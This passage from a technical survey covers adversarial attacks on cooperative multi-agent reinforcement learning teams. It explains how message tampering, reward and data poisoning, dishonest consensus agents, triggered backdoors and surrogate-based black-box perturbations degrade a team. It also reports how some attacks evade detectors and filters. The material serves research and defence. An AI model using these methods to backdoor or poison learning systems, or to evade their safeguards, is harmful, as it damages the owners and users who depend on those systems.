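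Across 18 tasks, including traffic control and drone swarms, Li, Mao and colleagues found that a team's robustness to disturbed actions was a poor guide to its robustness to disturbed observations, and vice versa. Teams trained with MADDPG coped better with disturbed actions, and those trained with MAPPO with disturbed observations. Even a team that tolerates small disturbances to every agent's actions may fail when one agent's observations are noisy. This is consistent with the ordering, which would guarantee safety from false observations only if the team could withstand full control of that agent's actions.

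### When false information reaches the teammates

The ordering can fail if the compromised agent tells its teammates what it observes. Suppose the box-pushing team has a fourth agent, a lookout that reports obstacles but doesn't push. An attacker who controls only the lookout's movements can do little direct harm. But if the attacker makes the lookout perceive an obstacle that isn't there, the lookout will report it. The other three agents will then stop, and the team's reward will fall from 10 to 0.

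The ordering holds again if an attacker who controls the agent's actions also controls its messages, because that attacker can then send the false report directly. Any comparison between the two kinds of attack therefore has to specify whether messages count as actions.

*Adversarial Attacks On Multi-Agent Communication* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) is an early study of false information spreading through messages. Its agents recognised objects from several viewpoints and shared the intermediate outputs of their neural networks, but they did not learn by reinforcement. A message altered too slightly to stand out could severely degrade the group's performance, though the effect weakened as the number of uncompromised agents grew.

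*Mis-spoke or mis-lead* (Xue, Qiu and colleagues, 2021) brought message attacks to reinforcement learning. The compromised agent keeps its trained policies for acting and for composing messages, but the attacker adds a third policy that alters each message before it is sent. The attacker trains this policy to lower the team's reward, with a penalty for large alterations, and does not need the parameters of the team's networks. The compromised agent still acts as it was trained to, so the damage begins when its teammates respond wrongly to the altered messages.

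Xue and colleagues first attacked CommNet, a method for learning to communicate, in a game where three predators hunt six prey. The attacker's alterations were random at the start of its training and had little effect. By the end, they reduced the team's return by 40%, or by 33% in a version of the game that penalised failed catches. With another method, TarMAC, the success rate for cars crossing a simple road junction fell from 99.9% to 87.2%.

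A filter that detected and reconstructed suspicious messages restored most of the lost performance. Xue and colleagues then froze the filter and retrained the attacker against it. The predators' return dropped by around 30% in one version of the game and 20% in the other, so the filter's initial success depended on the attacker not having adapted to it.

In *Finding the Weakest Link*, Standen and colleagues altered the messages that one agent receives. Their attacker knows the policies' parameters and may change each selected message by a Euclidean distance of at most 1. Messages are part of what the receiving agent observes, so this is an observation attack on that agent. The ordering therefore still applies unless the agent passes the false information on.

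The effect depends on how the team communicates. Standen and colleagues tested teams that share their observations and teams that use RIAL, in which agents learn to send short messages from a small fixed set. This attacker does not alter an agent's own sensor readings, so an agent that shares its observations still sends unaltered readings. With RIAL, an agent's next message can depend on the messages it has received, so false information may spread further.

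The table gives the team's reward without an attack and its lowest reward under any attack in the main comparison. Those attacks targeted roughly a quarter, half or three quarters of the time steps.

| Task | Shared observations: no attack | Lowest under attack | RIAL: no attack | Lowest under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | 1.56 | 0.48 | 0.68 | −0.01 |
| Predator and prey, grid | 42.4 | 31.4 | 38.8 | 36.6 |
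| Predator and prey, diagonal moves | 35.6 | 17.1 | 35.5 | 29.7 |
| Traffic Junction, small | −1.33 | −18.3 | −1.85 | −2.25 |
| Traffic Junction, large | −28.2 | −261.1 | −25.8 | −32.8 |

In the large Traffic Junction, with up to 20 cars, the RIAL team was much harder to disrupt even though it performed about as well without an attack. Altered messages changed the receiving car's action in at most 21% of attacked steps, compared with at least 96% when the cars shared observations.

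Changing an action did not always do damage. Standen and colleagues compared two older rules for choosing which car to attack and when, using the same method to alter the messages. With attacks on about three quarters of the steps, a rule based on the ratio between a car's highest and lowest action scores changed the action every time, but the reward stayed at −29.2. A rule based on the difference between those scores changed the action 96% of the time and reduced the reward to −261.1, with 22 collisions per episode instead of 0.14. The cars can only stop or go, so the difference in damage must come from which cars the attacker misled and when. A car that stops on an empty road loses a little time, while one that drives on at a busy junction may cause a crash.

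Limiting an attacker to small changes may not be justified for messages between agents. The limit makes sense for images because a person might notice large changes. Standen and colleagues point out in their survey that people may be unable to read the messages agents learn to send. An attacker who can intercept these messages might therefore replace them entirely.

Some of the altered messages helped the team. In the navigation task, where three agents have to find a landmark, attacks on about a quarter of the steps raised the reward from 1.56 to as much as 2.04 for the team that shared observations. If the teams had been well trained, as Standen and colleagues had assumed, an agent's own choice should have been the best available. They concluded that the evidence did not support this assumption.

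## What can an attacker do by changing rewards or the environment?

An attacker who controls a team's rewards during training can influence what it learns. Once the team's policies are frozen, false rewards usually change its recorded score but not its behavior, because only the learning algorithm uses the reward. The exception is a policy that takes the last reward as an input, since a false reward is then a false observation.

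Guo and colleagues tried a crude reward attack on SMAC, flipping the sign of the larger rewards. The agents learned to flee. They avoided doing serious damage to the enemy, and they avoided dying because a dead unit earns no further reward.

### Teaching the box-pushing team to idle

Suppose an attacker wants the box-pushing team to learn that agent 3 should idle while the other two push. The team earns 6 for this and 10 when all three push. One option is to lower the reported reward for "all push" by more than 4, say to 5. The attacker must then also lower the rewards for the two cases in which agent 1 or agent 2 idles instead, because those earn 6 as well. The attacker can instead raise only the reward for "agent 3 idles" by more than 4, say to 11.

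Raising the reward for the attacker's chosen action and lowering the rewards for the others teach the same behavior, but lowering requires a much smaller total change because the team tries the other actions less and less often as it learns. Suppose the attacker's choice is "agent 3 idles", training lasts 10,000 steps, and the team strays from that choice on 500 of them. Raising its reward means adding 5 on 9,500 steps, a total change of 47,500. Lowering the other rewards means subtracting at most 5 on 500 steps, a total of at most 2,500.

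Reporting a reward of 0 for everything else fails if the attacker wants agent 3 to push backward. The team already earns 0 for that, the lowest reward in the task, so pushing backward would only be as good as the alternatives. To make it better, the attacker has to report negative rewards for the alternatives, which an operator could easily notice, or keep adding a reward for pushing backward for as long as training lasts.

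### Poisoning a team while it learns

Liu and Lai (2023), in *Efficient Adversarial Attacks on Online Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, worked out when such attacks need little tampering. Their attacker sits between the environment and all the agents. It sees every state, action and reward, and it can replace any action on its way to the environment and any reward on its way to an agent. It aims to make the agents learn a target policy. Liu and Lai measure the size of an attack as the number of replaced actions plus the total change to the rewards, which lie between 0 and 1. They call an attack efficient and successful if both this sum and the number of departures from the target policy grow more slowly than the number of training steps T.

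Replacing actions also affects what agents learn, because each agent is unaware of the replacement and credits the outcome to the action it chose. Suppose agent 3 pushes when the attacker wants it to idle. The attacker makes it idle with probability 5/6 and push backward with probability 1/6. Pushing then appears to earn 5 on average while idling still earns 6, so agent 3 learns to idle even though the attacker hasn't changed the rewards. The 5/6 comes from Liu and Lai's rule for m agents. If c of them choose their target actions, the attacker carries out the full target joint action with probability (m + c)/(2m) and a worse joint action otherwise.

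The rule works only if some joint action is worse than the target for every agent, and sometimes there is none. In Liu and Lai's example, two agents each earn 1 if both cooperate, 0.5 if one defects and 0.1 if both defect. The attacker wants both to defect. No replacement can make the other choices look worse than 0.1, so the attacker has to make defecting look better. Even when both agents defect, it must sometimes replace their actions with more rewarding ones, and it must keep doing so indefinitely.

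Changing only the rewards has a similar limit if the falsified averages have to stay between 0 and 1. Liu and Lai prove this with a task of two steps, in which the attacker again wants both agents to defect throughout:

- In the first state, defecting together earns 0.2 and leads to a poor state with probability 0.9 and a good state with probability 0.1. Any other joint action reverses these probabilities.
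- In the second step, defecting together earns 0.1 in the poor state and 0.9 in the good one.

Agents that follow the target earn an average of 0.2 + 0.9(0.1) + 0.1(0.9) = 0.38. Agents that depart from it only in the first step earn an average of 0.1(0.1) + 0.9(0.9) = 0.82 from the second step alone, so departing remains the better choice even if the attacker reports a reward of 0 for it. The attacker therefore has to falsify the rewards for defecting, and the total change to the rewards grows with every episode.

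A mixed attack avoids both limits. Whenever an agent picks an action other than its target, the attacker replaces it with the target action and gives that agent a reward of 0. The environment then evolves the same way whatever the agents choose, so an agent can't reach better states by deviating. An agent that complies keeps its normal reward, which Liu and Lai assume is positive. The attacker needs to know the target policy but nothing about the environment or the learning algorithm, because it only has to check whether each action matches the target.

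The cost depends on how quickly the agents learn. Let R_min be the smallest reward that an agent earns at any step under the target policy. Each departure loses the agent at least R_min. An agent's regret is the total reward it loses compared with the best fixed policy in hindsight, and if its algorithm keeps regret below 𝓡(T), the agent can depart from the target at most about 𝓡(T)/R_min times. Each departure costs the attacker at most 2, for one replaced action and a reward lowered by at most 1. For m agents, the expected total is therefore at most

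2m𝓡(T)/R_min.

If regret grows with the square root of T, attacking a training run that is 100 times as long takes only ten times as much tampering. Better learners can be poisoned with less tampering because they stop making the choices that the attacker has to correct. But the bound is useless when R_min is 0, so even this attacker can't teach the box-pushing team to push backward without a lot of tampering.

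An attacker may know its goal but not which policy achieves it. Liu and Lai's black-box attacker first spends some episodes exploring. During these, it overrides all the agents' actions and always reports a reward of 1, so the agents can't tell good actions from bad ones. It then runs the mixed attack with the best policy it has found. If it explores for K^(2/3) of K episodes (about 46,000 of 10 million), both the total amount of manipulation and the attacker's loss grow no faster than K^(2/3).

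Liu and Lai ran the two-step task for 10 million episodes. Total tampering grew more slowly than the number of episodes under the mixed attack, but in proportion to it under the two simpler attacks. When they chose a target policy that met the conditions for the simpler attacks, all three were efficient. In another test, three robots collected cans, and the attacker wanted either to maximise the first robot's reward or to minimise the other two robots' rewards. The black-box attack did almost as well as the one that knew the target policy.

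These are small problems in which every agent sees the full state. The guarantees cover learning algorithms with a proven limit on regret, which QMIX and MAPPO lack. Liu and Lai's attacker can also give each agent a different reward, whereas a QMIX team learns from a shared reward. Above all, the attacker has access to every agent's actions and rewards, which is far more access than one compromised agent would provide.

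### Editing recorded experience

Some teams learn only from a fixed dataset of past episodes. An attacker can edit the rewards in that dataset before training begins and needs no further access. Wu, McMahan and colleagues (2022), in *Reward-Poisoning Attacks on Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, studied how to carry out this attack with the smallest total change to the rewards.

The attacker in Wu and colleagues' work makes each agent's target action dominant, or best for that agent whatever the others do. The attacker doesn't need to know the learning algorithm and only assumes that the agents will play an equilibrium of dominant actions if there is one. Since the agents estimate rewards from limited data, the attacker must also make the lowest plausible value of the target action exceed the highest plausible value of every alternative. Wu and colleagues show that finding the smallest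 changes that achieve this is a linear programme, a kind of optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently.

An attacker can waste effort by treating each agent as a separate learner. Suppose two agents choose between actions 1 and 2, and the attacker wants both to choose 1. Each earns 3 if both choose 1, and 0 if both choose 2. If they differ, the one that chose 1 earns 1 and the other earns 2. Action 1 is already dominant, because it earns 3 instead of 2 when the other agent chooses 1, and 1 instead of 0 when the other chooses 2. The attacker therefore doesn't need to change anything. But if it ignores the other agent's choice, it sees only that action 1 earned 3 or 1 and action 2 earned 2 or 0, so it might change the rewards unnecessarily.

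In larger teams, making an action dominant can require very large changes to the rewards. To make idling dominant for agent 3 of the box-pushing team, the attacker has to give it a higher reward than agent 3's other actions for all nine combinations of the other two agents' actions. With ten agents and three actions each, every agent faces 19,683 combinations. Wu and colleagues prove that for some datasets, the total change required grows exponentially with the number of agents.

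Their attack also requires the dataset to contain every joint action in every state at every time step. If one is missing, the attack cannot be guaranteed to work against some learners. A ten-agent team with three actions per agent has 59,049 joint actions, and records of a competent team would contain few joint actions in which several agents push backward. The attack's cost and this data requirement suggest that the method suits small teams, or attackers willing to assume more about the learners.

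### Poisoning through one member

Whether an attacker can poison a whole team through one agent depends on what the agents share while they learn. Agents trained with a single team reward have no separate reward channels, so if an attacker falsifies the reward, every agent learns from the false value.

*Poisoning Attacks on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Choi, Cho and Lee, 2025) gives an extreme example with simulated crawling robots. The attack added a cube to the arena, and as soon as one robot touched it, every robot received a reward of 100. Normally, a robot earned at most 1 per step for moving well and a bonus of 1 for reaching its goal. The robots abandoned their proper gait and their goals and rushed to the cube. The cube was a change to the environment, and it harmed the team by changing the reward.

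When each agent learns from its own rewards, an attacker can target just one agent. *Single-Agent Poisoning Attacks Suffice to Ruin Multi-Agent Learning* (2025) proves that corrupting one agent's payoffs can keep all the learners away from their only equilibrium, with total corruption that grows sublinearly with time. It also finds that algorithms that converge faster are more vulnerable, which is consistent with the amount of manipulation that Liu and Lai's mixed attack requires. But its theorems cover a class of games in which the players have separate payoffs, so they don't directly apply to a team with one reward.

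Other teams have no central trainer, and their agents learn by exchanging estimates. Figura, Kosaraju and Gupta (2021) attacked such a team in *Adversarial attacks in consensus-based multi-agent reinforcement learning*. Each agent has a private reward, and the team aims to maximise the average of these rewards. Every agent therefore estimates the average reward and the long-run value of each state. At each step, it adjusts its estimates using its own reward, sends them to its neighbours and replaces them with a weighted average of its own estimates and theirs.

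The dishonest agent sends its estimates like everyone else but skips the averaging. Suppose two honest agents estimate a quantity at 9 and the dishonest one sends 0. If all three averaged with equal weights, they would settle on 6. When the dishonest agent stays at 0, the honest agents go to 6, then 4, then about 2.7, and eventually approach 0. Their own rewards pull them back a little at each step, but the learning steps shrink over time while the averaging stays just as strong, so they still converge to the dishonest agent's estimate.

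Figura and colleagues prove that the honest agents' estimates converge to those of the dishonest agent. All the agents then improve their policies according to the dishonest agent's objective, which the attacker can set by choosing the rewards that agent learns from. The proof assumes one dishonest agent and estimates that are linear in fixed features.

In a test with neural networks, five agents had to reach different cells of a 6 × 6 grid without colliding. After 200 training episodes without an attack, all five reached their cells, but with one dishonest agent, only that agent reached its cell. This attacker controls a single team member and needs no access to the others' rewards or policies.

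In a follow-up, *Resilient Consensus-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, Figura, Lin and Liu (2021) changed the averaging to limit this influence. They proved that the honest agents then end up within a bounded distance of a local optimum for their own average reward if the dishonest agents' policies converge.

### Backdoors

The attacks above change a team's behavior all the time, so its owner may notice before deploying it. A backdoor leaves behavior normal until a particular signal, called the trigger, appears. The attacker corrupts training, but the damage comes later, when the policies are frozen.

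MARNet, an early attack of this kind on cooperative teams, put a backdoor into every agent. During training, it used an expert model to guide the poisoned agents' actions and altered the team reward to encourage the worst actions. One4All (Zheng and colleagues, 2023) needed a backdoor in only one agent, triggered by a certain distance between agents. These descriptions come from *BLAST* (Fang, Yan and colleagues, 2025; journal version 2026), which presents another single-agent attack.

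BLAST begins with a trained team. The attacker freezes all the agents except one and retrains that agent in four steps:

1. In most episodes, the agent earns the normal reward, so it keeps its old skills.
2. In 2% or 5% of episodes, depending on the task, an enemy unit performs the trigger. On one SMAC map, for example, it moves back and forth at set distances from the agent over five time steps.
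3. For the next 20 or 40 steps, the attacker replaces the agent's reward. The new reward has two equally weighted parts. One rises as the teammates' observations get closer to those recorded at the team's worst moment. The other counts the teammates that choose a different action from the one they would have chosen if the agent had behaved normally.
4. After this period, the normal reward returns.

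To compute the second part, the attacker runs each of these steps twice in a simulator, once with the agent's normal action and once with the harmful one. At deployment, the attacker no longer needs the simulator or any control over the agent, only a unit that can perform the trigger where the agent will see it.

Fang and colleagues tested BLAST on three SMAC maps: 3m and 8m, which have three and eight marines on each side, and 2s3z, the map that Lin and colleagues used.

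| Map and algorithm | Original team's win rate | With backdoor, no trigger | With backdoor and trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3m, QMIX | 98.3% | 95.2% | 0% |
| 3m, MAPPO | 97.5% | 94.1% | 13.2% |
| 8m, QMIX | 96.8% | 93.5% | 4.6% |
| 8m, MAPPO | 97.5% | 91.6% | 18.4% |
| 2s3z, QMIX | 95.9% | 92.8% | 1.9% |
| 2s3z, MAPPO | 97.9% | 90.8% | 16.7% |

After the trigger, the agent left the battle but stayed where its teammates could see it. Some followed it into bad positions, and the others stopped concentrating their fire. In the games that Fang and colleagues examined, all the teammates died before the agent did.

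Fang and colleagues describe this as leverage, because one agent brings down the whole team. But they don't compare BLAST with an agent that idles or acts at random for the same 20 or 40 steps. In Lin and colleagues' experiment on 2s3z, an agent that acted at random throughout the game cut a QMIX team's win rate to 3.4%, almost as low as the 1.9% under BLAST. The comparison is rough because the teams and the duration of the attacks differ, but much of BLAST's damage may come from the team losing a fighter.

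The part of the reward that steers teammates towards failure also did much more damage than the part that only changes their next actions. Against VDN on the map with eight marines, the first part alone reduced the win rate by 84.4% relative to the original team, and the second alone reduced it by 16.4%. Both together reduced it by 96.7%.

BLAST was hard to detect. Two methods that look for unusual patterns inside a neural network could not separate triggered from normal behavior. A third, BIRD, which searches for inputs that cause a sudden drop in reward, found the backdoor in only two of nine combinations of map and algorithm. Fang and colleagues attribute this to the delay between the trigger and the harmful actions, since existing defenses are designed for attacks where the two coincide. The backdoor lowered win rates slightly even without a trigger, by 7.1 percentage points for MAPPO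 on 2s3z, but an owner would notice only by comparing the team with a clean version.

The attacker needs considerable access before deployment. Fang and colleagues suggest the attacker could be a participant who contributes one agent to a shared system, or a contractor who trains the agents for someone else. If the team uses parameter sharing, a simple comparison of the agents' weights might expose the attack, because the retrained agent's weights would no longer match those of its teammates.

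In *Action-Perturbation Backdoor Attacks on Partially Observable Multiagent Systems* (Chen, Qiu and Zhang, 2026), one hostile agent's movements trigger backdoors in the other agents. Since those agents can't always see the hostile one, the attacker trains it to affect their observations efficiently. Only one agent is hostile from the start, but the attacker has to corrupt the training of all the others. *Model and Method*, another study of training-time attacks, lets the learners adapt to the poisoned experience.

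### When "state" means observation

Several papers use "state" for what an agent perceives. In Han and colleagues' 2024 work on "state-adversarial" multi-agent learning, the adversary changes the state each agent perceives but not the true state, so this is an observation attack. Demontis and colleagues define an observation as the state and reward that an agent perceives through its sensors, and note that it may differ from the actual state simply because sensors are imprecise.

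If every agent had perfect sensors, an observation attack would do nothing, but an environment attack could still do damage.

By this test, moving an obstacle into the box's path is an environment attack. The path is blocked for all three agents, and correcting their sensor readings wouldn't help because the readings are already right. The agents may find a way around the obstacle if they met similar ones in training.

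A false GPS signal changes a car's observations without changing its true position. An attacker can send the signal to one car in a team or to every car in an area. A misled car may then take a wrong turn and end up somewhere else, but its own action has changed the state. During training, the same signal can also be a reward attack, as in Behzadan and Munir's example, where the reward depends on the distance to a destination.

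*Camouflage Adversarial Attacks on Multiple Agent Systems* (2024) studies an attack that falls between changing the environment and changing observations. The attacker changes an object's appearance but not the object itself, and all the agents that look at it may see the same false appearance. Painting an obstacle to look like open floor, for example, physically alters the environment, but collisions with the obstacle work exactly as before, and agents that knew the true state would avoid it. For the team's decisions, this is therefore an observation attack delivered through the environment. An attacker who can alter each agent's readings separately has more freedom, since camouflage can't show different things to agents looking at the same object.

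Environment attacks can also target training. Rakhsha et al. (2020) study an attacker who changes the rewards or the transition probabilities so that a single agent learns a policy of the attacker's choice. The same idea applies to a team. Suppose the box can reach its goal through a short corridor or a long one, and the attacker blocks the short corridor throughout training, so the team learns to use the long one. After deployment, the team's frozen policies may keep using the long corridor even though the short one is open, because the agents never learned what happens when they take the short one. An attacker can therefore harm a team by changing the environment both before and after its policies are frozen, whereas false rewards only work before.

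In many of these cases, there is no compromised agent in the sense of one team member through which the attacker acts:

| Attack | What the attacker changes | Compromised agents |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and Lai's mixed attack | Actions and rewards during learning | Potentially all |
| Wu and colleagues' data poisoning | Recorded rewards | All, through their data |
| Figura and colleagues' consensus attack | One agent's learning rule and objective | One |
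| MARNet | Every agent's policy | All |
| One4All and BLAST | One agent's policy | One |
| False GPS signal sent to one car | That car's observations | One |
| Camouflaged object | What every agent looking at it sees | None |
| Moved obstacle | The state | None |

A defence that searches for a misbehaving team member could catch the consensus attacker, or the backdoored agent once it is triggered. It would miss an attacker who moves an obstacle, because every agent still follows its own policy and reads its sensors correctly.

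## How much must the attacker know about the team's policies?

An attacker who drags an obstacle into the box's path doesn't need to know anything about the agents' policies. But an attacker who makes small changes to an observation has to decide whether to raise or lower each number. When the attacker flipped agent 3's action from "forward" to "backward", it used the policy's weights to find the right directions. Without the weights, it has to find them another way or guess.

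From most to least, the attacker may have

1. the policies' parameters, and therefore their gradients;
2. the ability to query the policies, which means submitting observations of its choice and seeing the response;
3. the environment in which the team trained;
4. recordings of what the agents observed and what they did;
5. recordings of what they observed, without their actions;
6. only the number of agents and the size and range of their inputs.

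The order is rough, because one attacker may have the simulator but never have seen the team, while another may have hours of recordings but no simulator.

### Parameters and queries

An attacker who has the policies' parameters can compute the gradient at any observation and apply FGSM or an iterative method. This is the white-box case, although the survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024) also includes knowledge of the training data in its definition. Because a deployed team's parameters are usually frozen, a stolen copy stays useful until the owner retrains the team. The attacker still needs the current observation to compute the gradient, and the history too if the policy has memory.

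An attacker that can submit observations and see the resulting scores can use these queries in place of the network's parameters. Agent 3's observation was (0.5, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6), and "forward" scored 0.6 higher than "backward". Raising the first number to 0.51 increases this gap to 0.62, and lowering it to 0.49 reduces the gap to 0.58. Dividing the difference of 0.04 by the 0.02 between the two inputs gives 2, the same weight difference a white-box attacker would read from the network. Doing this for all four inputs takes eight queries.

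This is the finite-difference method, which Xiao, Pan and colleagues (2019) applied to single agents in *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*. It takes 2n queries to estimate each gradient for an observation with n numbers. The Stalker that Lin and colleagues attacked had 96 inputs, so each gradient would take 192 queries. A typical Atari policy, which receives four frames of 84 × 84 pixels, would need more than 56,000. Xiao and colleagues consider the basic method too slow for real-time use. They suggest reducing the queries by measuring a random sample of pixels and then exploring around the influential ones, and by reusing one perturbation on later frames. The number of queries hardly matters for a controller with few inputs, as *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning based Energy Management Systems* (2020) found for hybrid delivery vehicles.

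The method fails if a query returns only the chosen action. Agent 3 pushes forward whether its lead is 0.62 or 0.58, so the attacker learns nothing from such small changes. The attacker has to make larger changes until the action flips, which takes more queries and reveals less each time. The attacker can also use queries to search directly for a harmful perturbation. *Minimalistic Attacks* (2019) does this because its attacker cannot compute the gradient. The attacker uses the answers to its queries to look for the perturbation that most changes the policy's response.

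Query access is also hard to get. A robot at work receives one observation per step and acts on it, so an attacker can't make 192 hypothetical queries between steps. The attacker needs a copy of the policy to run separately, perhaps on a stolen robot whose software it can run but not read.

### Training a surrogate in the same environment

If the attacker can't query the policy but has the training environment, it can train its own policy for the same task. It computes perturbations on this surrogate policy and applies them to the real one. The attack works when the perturbations transfer, meaning they fool both policies.

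The box-pushing example shows why the surrogate doesn't have to match closely. FGSM uses only the sign of each weight difference. The real differences were 2, −1, 0.5 and −0.5. Suppose the surrogate's are 1.5, −1.2, 0.3 and 0.2. All four sizes are off, but only the last sign is wrong. The attacker therefore pushes three inputs the right way and one the wrong way, and the lead falls by ε(2 + 1 + 0.5 − 0.5) = 3ε instead of 4ε. The action flips once ε exceeds 0.2, compared with 0.15 for an attacker with the real weights.

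Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, tested whether attacks transfer between policies on four Atari games, using policies trained by three algorithms for each game. In the easier case, the attacker knew the training algorithm and the network's architecture but not the random starting weights. In the harder case, it didn't know the algorithm either. The attacks grew weaker as the attacker's knowledge fell, but even those transferred between algorithms lowered scores significantly in most games. Attacks that concentrated the whole perturbation on a few pixels lost very little of their effect when transferred this way. One possible reason is that these attacks only have to find the most influential inputs, which are probably the same across policies for a game more often than the direction in which to change every pixel.

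An attack can transfer well from one policy to another but poorly in the other direction. *Robustness to Adversarial Attacks in Learning-Enabled Controllers* (2020) compared policies trained by different algorithms for the same simulated robots. On the one-legged Hopper, 98% of the harmful states found for a PPO policy also worked against a policy trained with A2C, another common algorithm. Only 13% of those found for the A2C policy worked against the PPO policy. An attacker who has only a surrogate policy can't know beforehand how well its attack will transfer. However, *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that the choice of surrogate policies made little difference to its attack on two Atari games.

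These experiments all concern single agents. Attacking a team is harder if its members exchange the internal outputs of their networks, because only networks trained on those outputs can use them. *Zero-Query Transferable Pretend Benign Attacks with Amortized Online Generation for Cooperative Perception* (2026) raises this problem for vehicles that share what they perceive, and its attack uses several different surrogates.

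An attacker with only the simulator can train its own team, develop an attack against it, and hope the attack transfers to the real team. If the attacker can also run the real, frozen team in the simulator, it can train an adversarial policy against that team, as Lin and colleagues did in the first step of their attack. That step then requires no transfer, because the attacker trains against the same policies it will face.

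### Copying a team from recordings

An attacker without the simulator or the parameters may still be able to record the agents' observations and actions. It can use these recordings to train a surrogate network by imitation, so that the surrogate predicts an agent's action from its observation. This is easier when the agents share parameters, because every agent's recordings are then examples of the same network's behavior.

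In *Blackbox Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents Using Approximated Temporal Information*, Zhao, Shumailov and colleagues (2019) trained networks to copy single agents only by watching them. For agents trained with DQN, a standard algorithm for such games, the networks predicted the next action correctly 93% of the time in a pole-balancing task, 86% in Space Invaders and 97% in Pong. Perturbations computed on these copies lowered the agents' scores, but often only slightly more than random Gaussian noise did. The same was true of earlier attacks that had used more knowledge, and Zhao and colleagues concluded that every such experiment should include random noise as a baseline. They found the copies more useful for timing an attack, since a suitable change to the current observation could alter an action several steps later.

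In *Snooping Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Inkawhich, Chen and Li (2019) found copies more useful to the attacker. They, too, saw that small random noise badly disrupted ordinary Atari agents, so they trained their agents with noise and attacked only these hardened versions. Any remaining damage then had to come from the direction of the perturbation. The two results are consistent, because a well-aimed perturbation can do little extra damage to an agent that any noise already breaks.

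Their attacker eavesdrops on an agent but never touches its environment. They give the example of a vehicle that sends its camera feed to a server over one channel and receives commands over another, perhaps encrypted. What the attacker can train depends on which channels it can read:

- **Observations and actions.** It trains an imitator, which predicts the agent's next action. This did about as much damage as a surrogate trained in the real environment, in all four games.
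- **Observations and rewards.** It trains a network to predict how much reward will follow. This usually needed a larger ε to do the same damage.
- **Observations alone.** It trains a network to predict the next frame. This was generally weaker than the imitator, but about equal to it in Breakout, where the next frame follows almost entirely from the current one.

The last of these networks has no information about the agent's goal or available actions. Inkawhich and colleagues suggest that its perturbations still transfer because predicting the next frame requires attending to many of the same features as the agent does. In Pong, for example, both have to track the ball.

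### What "black-box" covers

Researchers have called nearly all of these attackers black-box, except those who have the parameters. In *Minimalistic Attacks*, the term means an attacker who can query the policy. Huang and colleagues use it for one who has the training environment and possibly the architecture. Zhao and colleagues call that attacker grey-box and reserve "strong black-box" for one who has neither. They are also inconsistent about an earlier attacker of Behzadan and Munir's, which they list in a table as having no access to the agent's weights or architecture but describe in the text as periodically sampling both.

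In work on poisoning, "white-box", "gray-box" and "black-box" can describe what the attacker knows about the environment or its own goal. Liu and Lai's white-box attacker knows the environment's transition probabilities and rewards. Their gray-box attacker knows only the policy it wants the agents to learn, and their black-box attacker knows only the reward it wants to maximise. None of the three definitions mentions the agents' parameters.

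The label "black-box" also doesn't separate what the attacker can access during preparation from what it can access during deployment. In *Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) describe their attack, AMI, as black-box because it doesn't use the other agents' parameters. Before deployment, however, the attacker trains in a simulator, where it has access to the true state and a reward. In *Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) claim a "strict black-box setting" for their attack, AdapAM, which computes its perturbations on an imitation of the team. But the attacker controls the environment during preparation and can override the agents' actions there.

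| Attack | Label | Preparation | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Black-box | Trains a surrogate in the agent's training environment | Reads and alters the agent's observations |
| Zhao and colleagues | Strong black-box | Records observations and actions | Reads observations and past actions, alters the current observation |
| Lin and colleagues | Black-box for the first step only | Runs the frozen team, chooses one agent's actions, uses the team's reward | Has that agent's parameters, reads and alters its observations |
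| Li and colleagues (AMI) | Black-box | Trains against the frozen team with the true state and a reward | Reads one agent's observations and chooses its actions |
| Chen and colleagues (AdapAM) | Strict black-box | Controls the environment and agents' actions, uses state and reward, trains an imitation | Reads the state to pick an agent, alters that agent's observation |

AMI and AdapAM assume similar access during preparation but very different access during deployment, and neither attacker is simply weaker than the other. AMI's attacker controls one agent and needs only what that agent observes. AdapAM's attacker controls no agent, but it must know the state of the whole environment at each step to decide whom to mislead.

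### Misalign: observations without actions

All the surrogates described so far require at least recorded actions or a place to train. In *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, first posted in August 2025 and since revised, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou asked whether an attacker could do without a surrogate. Their approach tries to make the agents disagree about the world instead of aiming for particular wrong actions. In SMAC, for instance, a team does well by concentrating its fire on the weakest enemy. If each agent perceives a different enemy as the weakest, the team spreads its fire.

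Their first attack, Misalign, reads the observations of all the agents but not their actions. It relies on the fact that agents in the same place at the same time tend to receive related information, so one agent's observation is partly predictable from the others'. The attack has two phases:

1. In preparation, the attacker records observations and trains an "alignment network" f to predict each agent's observation oᵢ from the observations o₋ᵢ of all the other agents. Training minimises the average error L(o) = (1/n) Σ ‖f(o₋ᵢ) − oᵢ‖², where n is the number of agents.
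2. In deployment, the attacker freezes f and looks for the perturbations that make this error as large as possible. It maximises L(o + δ) subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, using the gradient of f in place of the gradient of the agents' policies.

Suppose the three box-pushing agents normally get the same reading of the box's distance from its goal. The network then learns to predict each reading as the average of the other two, with no error. If the attacker raises two readings by ε and lowers the third by ε, the prediction is off by ε for each of the first two agents and by 2ε for the third. The average squared error rises from 0 to (1 + 1 + 4)ε²/3 = 2ε², the maximum possible here within the perturbation budget.

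This calculation uses neither the reward nor the policies. If the agents push forward regardless of the distance, the attack creates perfect disagreement but does no damage. Misalign therefore depends on a guess that the team's members act on the information they have in common.

### Hadamard: no reading at all

In the second attack, Hadamard, the attacker can alter observations but can't read them. The attacker knows only how many agents there are, how many numbers each agent's observation contains, and the range of those numbers.

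The attacker can't respond to what the agents perceive, so it tries to push them in directions as different from one another as possible. With two agents, it could use opposite directions, but three directions can't all be opposite to one another. Directions can all be perpendicular to one another, though, as long as there are no more of them than inputs. Andam and colleagues therefore require δᵢ · δⱼ = 0 for every pair of agents i and j. They also want every input to change by the full ε, to use the whole budget.

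A Hadamard matrix satisfies both conditions. It's a square grid of +1s and −1s in which any two rows are perpendicular. The attacker takes one row per agent and multiplies it by ε. With four inputs, three agents could receive

- ε(+1, +1, +1, +1),
- ε(+1, −1, +1, −1),
- ε(+1, +1, −1, −1).

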